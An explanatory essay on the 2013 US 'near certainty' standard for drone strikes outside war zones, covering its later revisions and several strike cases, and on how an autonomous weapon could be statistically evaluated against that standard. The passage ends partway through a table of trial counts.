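# The 2013 "Near Certainty" Rule for Drone Strikes as a Test for Autonomous Weapons

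## What the rule requires and whether it still applies

In May 2013 President Barack Obama signed rules for strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and away from war zones. Officials could order a strike only with "near certainty" that the target was present and near certainty that no non-combatant would be harmed. The rules appear in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), dated 22 May and known in government as the Presidential Policy Guidance (here, "the 2013 Guidance"). "Direct action" means lethal strikes and capture operations. The government kept the text secret until 5 August 2016, when it released a redacted copy after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU hosts that copy as the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2013).

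The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that armed drones are remotely piloted aircraft. By 2013 the United States had been carrying out lethal strikes outside recognised battlefields for about eleven years, according to the ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2023). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* draws on a leaked classified study of how the government approved strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Commanders needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the president, and a single dissent stopped the operation. Two independent forms of intelligence also had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group.

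An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone whose crew picks the target and fires is not autonomous in this sense, however much software it carries. Usage varies, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. The released text of the 2013 Guidance has no provision for such weapons. It was written for a process with lawyers, intelligence analysts and cabinet officers at every stage. Applying the rule to a machine requires separating the judgements the machine would make at the moment of attack from those people would already have made weeks before.

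### The text of the 2013 Guidance

The first near certainty condition depends on the type of target. An "identified high-value terrorist" is a known person whom officials have approved for lethal action. Before striking, officials must be nearly certain that the individual they are targeting is the lawful target and that he is at the place where the strike will land. The Guidance also allows strikes on other terrorist targets, such as a vehicle bomb or an explosives store, if officials are nearly certain that a lawful terrorist target is present.

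The second condition is near certainty that the action will not injure or kill non-combatants. This requirement stays the same however valuable the target is, whereas the ordinary law of war can allow more expected casualties for a more valuable target.

The Guidance defines non-combatants as individuals whom the law of armed conflict protects from being made the object of attack. It excludes anyone who is targetable as part of a belligerent party, taking a direct part in hostilities, or targetable in national self-defence. An armed man standing next to the target may therefore be either a non-combatant, whose injury would breach the rule, or a second lawful target, depending on a legal judgement about his membership or conduct. A camera can count the people in a compound, but counting the non-combatants also requires that judgement about each person.

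The document requires near certainty that officials have found the right man in the right place with nobody else at risk, but it words the test for putting him on the list differently. A known individual is eligible for lethal action only if his activities pose "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". When the deputies (the second-ranking officials of the departments involved) review a name, they ask whether they can conclude "with confidence" that he meets that standard, taking account of credible information that casts doubt on it. Their file must note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence.

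Lethal force has further preconditions:

- capture is not feasible at the time of the operation;
- the authorities of the country concerned cannot or will not deal effectively with the threat;
- no other reasonable alternative exists.

The government redacted one more condition. The three legible ones call for judgments about politics and military practicality that a weapon's sensors over the target could not settle. People would still make those judgments if the weapon were autonomous, but the answer to the first, whether capture is feasible, could change between approval and attack. A man who was out of reach in the morning may be driving towards a checkpoint by noon, and the Guidance requires officials to pursue capture if it becomes feasible.

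Section 1.E matters most for a working test because it requires the agencies that conduct strikes to write "harmonized policies and procedures" for assessing both kinds of near certainty. If the agencies ever defined near certainty in practical terms, such as a number of sources or hours of surveillance, they would have done so in those procedures, which the Guidance does not reproduce. The Guidance adds only, in section 1.F, that agencies must use all reasonably available resources to establish a target's identity before killing him.

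The released text does not define near certainty with a number, such as a percentage or an error rate. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* considers its practical meaning still an open question, according to an assessment of the later Biden rules in Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

Both conditions open with the words "absent extraordinary circumstances". Section 5 covers such circumstances in two tiers. Under 5.A, an agency facing a fleeting opportunity against an already approved target may ask to depart from its operational plan. Its lawyers review the request and the president decides. The near certainty conditions still apply, again absent extraordinary circumstances. Section 5.B preserves the president's power to approve any lawful strike outside the policy. One example in the text is a strike on someone who threatens the people of another country but not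 Americans.

After a strike, the agency responsible had 48 hours to send a written report to the National Security Staff at the White House. The report had to cover the number of combatants killed or wounded, any collateral damage, the munitions used, and why the agency had decided that the operation met its criteria. The last item would be difficult to report for an autonomous weapon, because someone would have to reconstruct within 48 hours why the machine had treated the criteria as met.

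Section 8.A provides that the Guidance creates no right enforceable at law against the United States or its officers, so a bystander's family could not sue on the ground that officials had lacked near certainty.

### Reasonable certainty and the law of war

For ordinary US military targeting, a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual defines "positive identification" as reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military target. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* quotes the definition. The usual account is that this lower standard satisfies the law, and that Obama added near certainty as an extra policy requirement.

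Just Security's article disputes the second half of that account. It starts from two legal duties, to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt and to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. What is feasible depends on circumstances. An official approving a strike days ahead, far from any battlefield, with repeated chances to attack and no troops in danger, can find out much more than a platoon leader under fire with seconds to decide and one pair of binoculars, and would be unreasonable not to. The article cites Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, a military lawyer, who wrote that for senior commanders with ample intelligence and time, reasonableness "may very well approach certainty". The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn and the Red Cross take similar positions. On this reading, the law itself may require something close to near certainty where the 2013 Guidance applied, and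 no president can waive that requirement.

The article concedes that the argument covers only whether a person is a lawful target. The law of war does not require an attacker to know that a particular lawful target is present. If every man in a building is an enemy fighter, the attacker may strike without knowing whether the commander is among them. The requirement of near certainty that the target was present was therefore a policy choice, and an administration could lower that standard without breaking the law of war.

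Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to the whole habit of treating certainty as one fixed threshold. The 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, Additional Protocol I, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". The diplomats who drafted it never settled how much doubt that meant. States have in practice attacked targets despite some doubt, and several have said that the answer varies with the situation. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the tolerable amount of doubt rises with the value of the target. They express this as an inequality that has to hold before an attack is lawful:

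V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

The left side contains the military value of the result the attacker wants and the probability of achieving it. The right side contains the weight given to unintended harm to civilians and the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the result is the product of the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the strike kills, and the strength of the link between that death and the result. The probability of harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike kills.

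A little arithmetic shows where this leads. For a human target the chance that the strike kills is usually the same on both sides, so it cancels. Suppose also that the death would certainly bring the desired result. If p is the probability of a correct identification, the condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > V(harm) / V(effect)

An attacker who weighs a mistaken killing ten times as heavily as the gain needs p above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two weigh the same, p must exceed 50%. If the gain is worth ten times the harm, a p of 10% is enough. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, since nobody can put units on these values, and they accept that mere speculation never justifies an attack. But they say that a valuable enough target may merit attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification.

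The 2013 rule sets the same near certainty for the head of a network as for a minor figure, even though many of the people it covered were by definition "high-value", the class for which the formula tolerates the most doubt. The objection is persuasive as an account of the law on a battlefield, but it is less persuasive against near certainty as a policy, because governments often bind themselves more tightly than the law does. Schmitt and Schauss cite the 2013 standard as an example of a certainty requirement adopted for policy reasons. To apply a fixed threshold, a machine would need a reliable estimate of whether the identification is right. To apply the formula, it would also need someone to supply the value of the target and the weight of a civilian life.

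### Switching the rule off

The 2013 Guidance did not apply in an "area of active hostilities", a place the US government treats as a war zone. Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria were exempt under both Obama and Trump, according to Charlie Savage. The ACLU objects in *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* that the Obama administration never defined the term.

In the summer of 2016, Libya's prime minister asked for help driving Islamic State fighters out of the coastal city of Surt. The administration deemed Surt an area of active hostilities, and the near certainty rule ceased to apply there. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*, quoting the *New York Times*, gives a count of 420 airstrikes from August to the time of the report. The label had a factual basis, since there was a ground battle in Surt. Still, Lawfare's commentary reasonably concludes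 that reclassifying a place was easy because the Guidance only stated the sitting president's preferences.

Press reports have also described a waiver for CIA strikes in Pakistan that removed the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans. The waiver is unconfirmed. It does not appear in the released text of the Guidance, though it could be in the redacted passages, and section 5.B would have allowed the president to grant it. Even if the reports are right, they concern the threat requirement, and it is unclear whether the near certainty conditions still applied.

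Self-defence is a third way to avoid the near-certainty requirement. The Trump rules of 2017 do not cover lethal action that a unit takes to defend itself, and the Biden rules of 2022 let agencies defend personnel and partner forces under attack or threatened with imminent attack. Regional commands can typically authorise such strikes themselves, as CBS News notes.

### The rules that followed

The first Trump administration replaced the 2013 Guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, the 2017 Principles. President Joe Biden suspended them when he took office. In October 2022 he approved stricter rules in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the 2022 Memorandum. According to Kokotakis (2023), it covered every country except Iraq and Syria. The public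 learned little about the new rules at the time. The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022), the unclassified notice to Congress, promised "rigorous standards" but did not mention near certainty.

| | 2013 Guidance | 2017 Principles | 2022 Memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Near certainty that the target is present | Standard redacted; reported as reasonable certainty | Near certainty of membership in an approved group; wording on the approved target partly redacted |
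| Non-combatants | Near certainty of no injury or death | Near certainty of no injury or death | Near certainty of no injury or death |
| Exceptions | Extraordinary circumstances; variations approved by the president | Variations through interagency review | Variances approved by the president |
| Report after a strike | 48 hours | 14 days after the operation or campaign ends | 48 hours, then a formal report within 7 days |
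| In force | 2013 to 2017 | From 2017, suspended in 2021; again since 30 January 2025 | October 2022 to 30 January 2025 |

The 2017 Principles are redacted where the standard for the target's presence would appear. Human Rights Watch (2017), working from press reports, described the change as a move from near certainty to reasonable certainty. In 2013, near certainty that non-combatants would not be hurt was a condition for acting. The 2017 Principles kept that standard but changed the wording slightly, committing the government to "take extraordinary measures to ensure with near certainty" that non-combatants would not be hurt. They also loosened the reporting duty by letting an agency running a long campaign wait to report until two weeks after it ended.

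The 2022 Memorandum went beyond Obama's text by requiring near certainty that the person targeted was a member of a listed terrorist group. The 2013 conditions had not put it in those terms. The memorandum's annex of definitions has an entry for "near certainty", but the government appears to have redacted the wording, so outsiders cannot read any definition officials may have agreed on.

Country-level rules could be weaker than the headline policy. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Common Dreams (2021), Biden's review of the Trump rules found that those for certain countries kept the near certainty standard for women and children but often required only reasonable certainty for adult men. This evidence is officials' description to a newspaper, not the country rules themselves, but it fits the 2017 text, which permits variations from its own standards. The exception reduced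 protection where identification was hardest. Savage explains that it is easier to be fairly sure that no women or children are present than to know whether an armed man is a terrorist or a farmer.

### The policy in 2026 and the boat strikes

On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the 2022 Memorandum and brought back the 2017 Principles. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, covering 2025, confirms this and describes the Principles as the framework for direct action since then. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more latitude over whom to strike. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster and would raise the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths.

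There has been no public sign of a replacement since February 2026. That is weak evidence of continuity, because a president can override these policies without telling anyone. Even whether a strike took place can be disputed. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed drone strikes in Yemen that officials deny. On paper, then, strikes still require the 2013 rule's near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed, subject to variations, but probably no longer its near certainty that the target is present.

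The largest recent series of strikes away from war zones may not fall under even that half. Since 2 September 2025, US forces have been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that officials accuse of carrying drugs. The Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA, 2026) counted 221 deaths in 63 strike videos by July 2026, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports a further attack on 30 November. The White House report justifies the campaign by the president's constitutional authority and by self-defence against groups designated as terrorist. It gives no standard of certainty and does not make clear whether the 2017 Principles apply to these strikes.

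The standard is known only from leaks and briefings. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Responsible Statecraft, the military order of 5 August 2025 behind the campaign requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members of a drug trafficking organisation or affiliated with one, but does not require positive identification of any individual. "Positive identification" must here mean knowing who someone is, since the Joint Chiefs' manual uses the phrase to mean reasonable certainty. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Pentagon briefers similarly told Congress that a link to a designated group or an affiliate was enough.

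The words "affiliated with" loosen the test more than the change of adjective does. An attacker can be very sure that a deckhand has some connection to smugglers without knowing anything that would make him a lawful target. One former official who had read the order told the *Post* that some of the dead may have had only a tenuous link to any organised drug-running. The Intercept (2026) reports that a Pentagon official has conceded that the first boat, with 11 people aboard, may have been carrying trafficking victims. The administration says that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. A legal analysis in Just Security rejects that claim and holds that human rights law governs the strikes. On that view, even certainty about membership would not make them lawful.

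## How strikes under the rule turned out

The US government has published two counts of the people killed by its strikes outside war zones during Obama's presidency, both from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers January 2009 to December 2015 and reports 473 strikes, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) adds 53 strikes, which killed 431 to 441 combatants and one non-combatant.

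Independent estimates are much higher. ODNI acknowledges that non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for 2009 to 2015 range from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. Anyone comparing an autonomous weapon with the people who ran these strikes has to decide first which count to believe.

### Why the counts differ

ODNI offers three explanations for the difference between its figures and outside estimates. The government can draw on intercepted communications, informants and drone video, so it may know that someone whom outsiders counted as a civilian belonged to an armed group. It also watches a site before, during and after a strike, and can often check how many people died there. And some outside estimates rely on local media, where terrorist groups plant false stories. All three explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because ODNI published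 totals without listing the strikes.

Much of the argument is about how to count unidentified men. Critics had long accused the government of treating every man of fighting age near a target as a combatant. ODNI denies this in a footnote, and says it counts the dead as non-combatants when there is too little evidence to call them combatants.

ODNI's standard leaves open how much evidence is needed to count a dead man as a combatant. Its examples of relevant evidence include doing work for a group that resembles a soldier's, giving or carrying out orders, and acts that "reliably connote meaningful integration into the group". Analysts could reach different totals for the same deaths depending on how strictly they applied these criteria. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) quotes a former official, whom it describes as the policy's author, as saying that "the U.S. figures undercount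 civilian casualties".

The independent counts are also weak, because they depend mostly on press reports from places that few reporters can reach. Their wide range shows how much is guesswork.

### What the totals conceal

More than four of the seven years in the first count came before Obama signed the 2013 Guidance. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that ODNI did not state when or where the strikes took place, so nobody can separate the deaths under the rule from the earlier ones. Zenko writes in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* that the total presumably also combines CIA strikes with military ones, and drone strikes with those by manned aircraft.

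Dividing deaths by strikes gives 0.14 to 0.25 non-combatant deaths per strike. This would mean a failure rate of 14% to 25% only if every death came from a different strike. If each strike that killed non-combatants killed five, there were only 13 to 23 such strikes, or about 3% to 5% of the total. The failure rate could be higher than the deaths alone suggest, because the rule also forbids injuring non-combatants and ODNI counted only the dead.

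The 2016 figure is easier to interpret because the whole year fell under the 2013 Guidance and the one recorded non-combatant death can only have come from one strike. By the official count, then, one strike in 53, or about 2%, killed a non-combatant. ODNI found no discrepancy that year between its own assessments and credible outside reports of non-combatant deaths. But 53 is far too few to include the hundreds of airstrikes on Surt, where the rule did not apply, so the 2% figure leaves out the largest air campaign that could have raised it.

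### The fall in civilian deaths in Pakistan

Raman and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find out whether the rule itself saved lives, using data on strikes in Pakistan. The data came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that collected casualty reports for each strike, and they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. Their text mentions 351 strikes, but their table adds up to 430, which is also the number in their Brookings summary for a wider audience, *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here’s how*. They divide the data at July 2011 and, separately, at Obama's announcement of the rule in May 2013, so the figures for the period in between can be found by subtraction.

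| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

The first row includes strikes under George W. Bush, and 81 of its deaths occurred in October 2006. Even without that month, the decline is very large.

To test whether it was sudden, Raman and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. It fits one trend line to the months before a cutoff and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. In its basic form the model is

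y = α + βC + f(t) + ε

Here y is the number of civilian deaths in a month, α is a baseline, and C is 0 before the cutoff and 1 after it. The term f(t) is the trend over time, and ε is random variation. The result of interest is β, the size of the jump.

With July 2011 as the cutoff and 22 months of data on each side, the researchers estimate that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month and about two per strike, while the share of the dead who were combatants rose by almost 20 percentage points. They then simulated the later strikes by giving each one a death toll drawn at random from Obama's earlier strikes. Comparing the simulated tolls with the real ones, they estimate that 320 civilian deaths were averted.

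The evidence for a sudden drop in deaths is weaker than the evidence for a decline. Under the most cautious of the three calculations, a drop in monthly deaths at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Widening the window to 48 months shrinks the drop to about 8.5 deaths and raises that probability to 14%. An analysis of individual strikes instead of monthly totals also showed no sudden drop, even though officials apply the rule to one strike at a time.

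Raman and colleagues argue that officials were already following the policy before its announcement in May 2013, which would explain how it could have caused a drop in 2011. After interviewing officials of the period, including Luke Hartig, a former senior director for counterterrorism at the National Security Council who helped to write the policy, they concluded that the standard had spread through the system 18 to 30 months before the speech. Strikes on people whom analysts had positively identified replaced strikes based only on suspicious behaviour, and commanders gave more weight to estimates of collateral damage. In *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, a review of a later book by Lushenko and Raman, Chapa harshly criticises several of their other claims but accepts the 2011 date as settled.

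The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer wrote that Obama's limits had an effect "only at the margins". The Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* replies that critics like him measure from 2013, after most of the improvement had already happened.

Other causes could have produced the same decline:

- **Fewer strikes.** The monthly average fell from 5.2 to 3.2. This cannot be the main explanation, because deaths per strike fell much further.
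- **Better technology.** Raman and colleagues answer that better drones still harm civilians if the standard permits it. That is true, but a sharper camera or a smaller warhead would save some lives under any standard.
- **Different targets.** By 2011 the United States had killed many of the most dangerous leaders in Pakistan, and those who remained may have changed their habits. The researchers found no jump in the number of strikes or of combatant deaths at the cutoff, which counts against a sudden change of this kind but not against a gradual one.
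- **Other events in 2011.** Their statistical test places the break between May and August of that year. US commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May, and relations between the two countries deteriorated. The method cannot separate the effect of a new standard from anything else that changed in the same months, and the researchers lacked the data to use another country as a comparison.

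Interviews narrowed the start date to a one-year window, and a search for the sharpest break in the casualty figures helped to pick July 2011. Testing for a jump at a point chosen because the numbers change there makes a positive result more likely. Two operations in July 2012, a year after the supposed start, still killed a considerable number of civilians.

Stricter practice probably saved lives in Pakistan, though the figure of 320 is too precise. The result may not apply in other countries. According to Brookings, strikes in Somalia and Yemen sometimes followed a looser standard because they were meant to defend US forces.

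### The wedding convoy near Radda

On 12 December 2013, less than seven months after Obama signed the Guidance, a US drone fired four Hellfire missiles at a convoy of 11 vehicles near Radda in central Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) reconstructs the attack from interviews with relatives, two of whom saw it, and with journalists and officials. Between 50 and 60 people were taking a bride to her husband's village. A drone had been audible overhead, and its sound grew louder after the convoy stopped to wait for a car with a flat tyre. Three or four men jumped out of a Toyota pickup and ran. The first missile hit the pickup. The other three landed close by and sent shrapnel through four more vehicles. The strike killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 people.

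Unnamed US officials told the Associated Press that the target was Shawqi al-Badani, a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). They blamed him for a plot that had closed 22 US diplomatic posts that August, and said he was wounded but escaped. Two Yemeni officials also said he was in the pickup. The relatives said he was not there and that they had never heard of him. Some witnesses told the journalist Iona Craig that a second wanted man, Nasr al-Hotami, was in the vehicle. The Guidance required a threat to Americans, but a Yemeni official who described al-Hotami as "a local bad guy" had no information linking him to plots against the United States.

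The strike may therefore have met the first near certainty condition, if al-Badani really was in the pickup, but it almost certainly failed the second. Two days after the strike, the provincial governor and the regional military commander apologised to the families and called the killings a mistake. They handed over about $159,000 and 101 assault rifles, a traditional gesture of apology. Three present and former Yemeni officials told Human Rights Watch that civilians were among the dead. Its researchers could not visit the site. They accept that AQAP members may have joined the procession, but conclude that some, if not all, of the casualties were civilians.

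The US government never publicly acknowledged the strike. A White House spokeswoman referred Human Rights Watch to a Yemeni statement that the dead were "dangerous senior al-Qa’ida militants". Officials disclosed two internal investigations, but PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reports that they refused to release the details. According to The Nation's *The Men We Kill, and the Men We Don’t*, officials told the Associated Press that both investigations found that every man killed belonged to AQAP.

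The convoy reportedly drew suspicion partly because it consisted of men with rifles. Ordinary wedding processions in rural Yemen also consist of armed men, because men and women celebrate separately and tribesmen commonly travel armed. If analysts mistook a wedding procession for a militant convoy, reviewers with the same assumptions could have repeated the mistake after the strike. And if ODNI followed the inquiries' findings, it officially counted all 12 people killed at Radda as combatants.

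Human Rights Watch also asks why US forces did not strike before or after the procession if they were tracking al-Badani or al-Hotami. US forces could be nearly certain about one passenger without knowing who was in the vehicles around him.

### The hostages Weinstein and Lo Porto

The United States openly admitted the second failure. In January 2015 it struck an al-Qaeda compound on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border and killed two aid workers al-Qaeda was holding there, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The Obama White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015) describes the decision.

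Officials had hundreds of hours of surveillance of the compound, almost continuous in the last days. They looked for credible intelligence that contradicted their assessment, and a "red team" of analysts who had not worked on the case tried to find flaws in it. They concluded with near certainty that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that no civilians would be harmed. They were right about the al-Qaeda leaders, and the strike killed Ahmed Farouq, an American who was a leader of the group's South Asian branch, but it also harmed civilians.

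Earnest confirmed that the strike had targeted the compound, not Farouq or any other named person. He said the same of another strike that month, which killed the American al-Qaeda spokesman Adam Gadahn. The Guidance still required near certainty that a lawful target was present. Earnest repeatedly described the compound as "frequented" by al-Qaeda leaders, which does not establish that any of them were there at the time of the attack.

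The surveillance failed because the captors were hiding the hostages. If a prisoner never leaves a windowless room, a camera outside records the same scene whether he is there or not, so another hundred hours of video does not change the odds that he is inside. A different kind of source might have helped, or an estimate of how often al-Qaeda compounds of that type held prisoners. Earnest said that if officials had detected a civilian, they could not have reached near certainty. They therefore seem to have treated not seeing a civilian as strong evidence that none was there.

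The government did not realise its mistake at first. Signs that Weinstein might be dead appeared in the weeks after the strike, but intelligence agencies did not conclude with high confidence until April that a US operation had killed him. The report that the Guidance required within 48 hours therefore could not have recorded his death, and an evaluator who relied on those reports would have marked the strike as a success.

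In *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto*, Obama (2015) took responsibility and ordered a review, but said that on an initial assessment the operation was "fully consistent with the guidelines". The government promised compensation to both families. The ACLU responded that the United States "quite literally didn’t know who it was killing" and that its real standards were lower than its stated ones. White House press secretary Josh Earnest strongly disagreed, and said that in such a remote region "absolute certainty is just not possible".

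Near certainty allows for occasional error, so one wrong judgement does not prove that officials broke the rule. But officials can follow every step and still be far less reliable than they believe, and no one could tell without the results of many strikes, including the ones that seemed to go well.

### Kabul under a lower standard

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces believed the car was carrying explosives for an attack on troops at the airport. One of the dead, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

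The near certainty rule did not govern the Kabul strike. According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, a US Central Command review found that forces had tracked the car for about eight hours and fired on a standard of "reasonable certainty". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds that this lower standard reportedly applied to the risk to civilians as well as to the target. Forces were wrong about both, whereas in the 2015 compound strike officials had at least identified the place correctly.

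Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). One error was that nobody noticed a child just before the strike.

A higher standard might have prevented the attack by making the crew wait for better evidence, though they believed waiting would put troops at risk. It might not have corrected the confirmation bias, because people who read each new fact as support for what they already think can become nearly certain of something false. To catch such an error, someone would have had to look for signs that the driver was innocent.

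## How to measure a machine against the rule

The public record of past strikes is too small and too disputed to show how reliable the people responsible for them were. A machine is easier to study in one respect, because engineers can run its software through thousands of scenes and record what it would have attacked, without firing a weapon. Turning those runs into evidence about near certainty takes several steps, and an error in an early step makes the later numbers meaningless.

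### Define a failure

Near certainty is a judgement that officials make before a strike. To test a machine, an evaluator has to replace it with claims that turn out true or false for each strike. For an attack on a named person, two claims cover the rule:

- the approved person was at the point of impact when the weapon hit;
- the strike did not injure or kill any non-combatant.

The White House text lists the two conditions separately, and a strike has to satisfy both. If each condition holds in 99% of strikes, both together could hold in as few as 98%. If each holds in 95%, both together could hold in as few as 90%.

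The machine has to be scored on each strike as a whole. Vision researchers usually score each person or object separately, which gives a better result. Suppose a system detects 99% of the people in view and its misses are independent. With 50 people present, roughly the number in the wedding convoy near Radda, it would miss at least one person about 40% of the time.

When calculating the failure rate, the evaluator should count only the attacks the machine would have carried out. A weapon that never fires would never break the rule, so the evaluator should also report the share of lawful opportunities to attack that the machine passed up.

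Some cases will stay unresolved because, after many real strikes, nobody can establish whether a dead man was a combatant. Dropping these cases would remove the hardest ones from the test, and counting them all as successes would hide possible failures. A cautious evaluator would report the failure rate twice, counting the unresolved cases first as successes and then as failures. Rules for counting these cases would belong in the common procedures that section 1.E of the Guidance required agencies to write.

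### Choose a number

US intelligence analysts already use a numerical range for a phrase very similar to "near certainty". ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "nearly certain" as a probability of 95% to 99%, and the next step down, "very likely", as 80% to 95%.

The directive's range of 95% to 99% is a reasonable place to start, since it is what the government's own analysts mean by nearly the same phrase, but it does not define the 2013 rule. The directive governs written intelligence analysis, not the approval of strikes, and James Clapper signed this version in January 2015, more than a year and a half after Obama signed the Guidance. The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement, which depends on things like the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst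 could think something 97% likely on thin evidence. The released Guidance does not make clear whether near certainty refers to likelihood, the strength of the evidence, or both.

The two ends of that range are far apart in practice. At 99% per strike, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent strikes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each strike has a 95% chance of meeting the standard, the chance of at least one failure in 100 strikes is more than 99%, and the expected number of failures is about five. At 99.9%, which is above the top of the directive's scale, the chance of at least one failure is still about 10%.

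Testing cannot show which figure is right, because the choice is about how many wrongful deaths a policy will accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes this choice the first stage of a scheme for certifying civilian AI systems. A public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use before anyone runs a test. The scheme follows aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation.

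### Check the machine's confidence

An image classifier typically attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each label it assigns. A score of 0.99 looks like a 99% probability, but it is only the output of a calculation, and it may bear little relation to how often the classifier is right. Calibration is the match between the two. To measure it, testers sort the predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of correct answers in it. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

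ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. An error of 0.2 means confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

A low average calibration error is not enough. If one passer-by in 1,000 is a target, a system that gives everyone a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish targets from anyone else. The average error can also be low when the top bin is poorly calibrated, and that is the bin that matters for a weapon that fires only above a high threshold.

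*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how calibration changes as image quality gets worse. The study used 16 image models, eight of them pre-trained on satellite or aerial pictures, and trained a simple classifier on top of each to label scenes in four collections of overhead images. It then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with a calibration error of about 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error rose above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 models. At the highest level, accuracy was 15%. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and motion blur did less.

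The usual remedies did not restore calibration. Rescaling the scores with a correction fitted on 400 clean images left the error under cloud almost unchanged (from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pre-trained on overhead imagery). A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Letting the models abstain on the tenth of cases where they were least confident helped less as conditions worsened, and eventually not at all, because many of the wrong answers came with high scores. This result suggests that holding fire when confidence is low, an obvious safeguard for an autonomous weapon, could fail in the poor conditions where it is most needed.

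The experiment used pictures of land, not people, the damage to the pictures was synthetic, and the researchers did not retrain the underlying models. It therefore gives no error rate for any weapon, but it does show that good calibration on clean test images is poor evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

Testers can disagree about what counts as a correct detection of a person seen from the air. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied thermal images from drones in which a person fills 0.09% of the picture on average. The standard test accepts a detection if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. For a person four pixels wide and twelve high, an error of two pixels sideways and one vertically cuts the overlap to 0.30, so the detection fails. A measure based on distance gives the same detection a score of 0.87. Of the detections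 that failed the overlap test with no other person nearby, 84% passed the distance test. A system's measured calibration therefore depends on which definition of a correct detection the tester picks. For a weapon, the tester should base that choice on the size of the warhead and how close bystanders are likely to be.

### Count the trials

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough trials to make that probability 5% or less.

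| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
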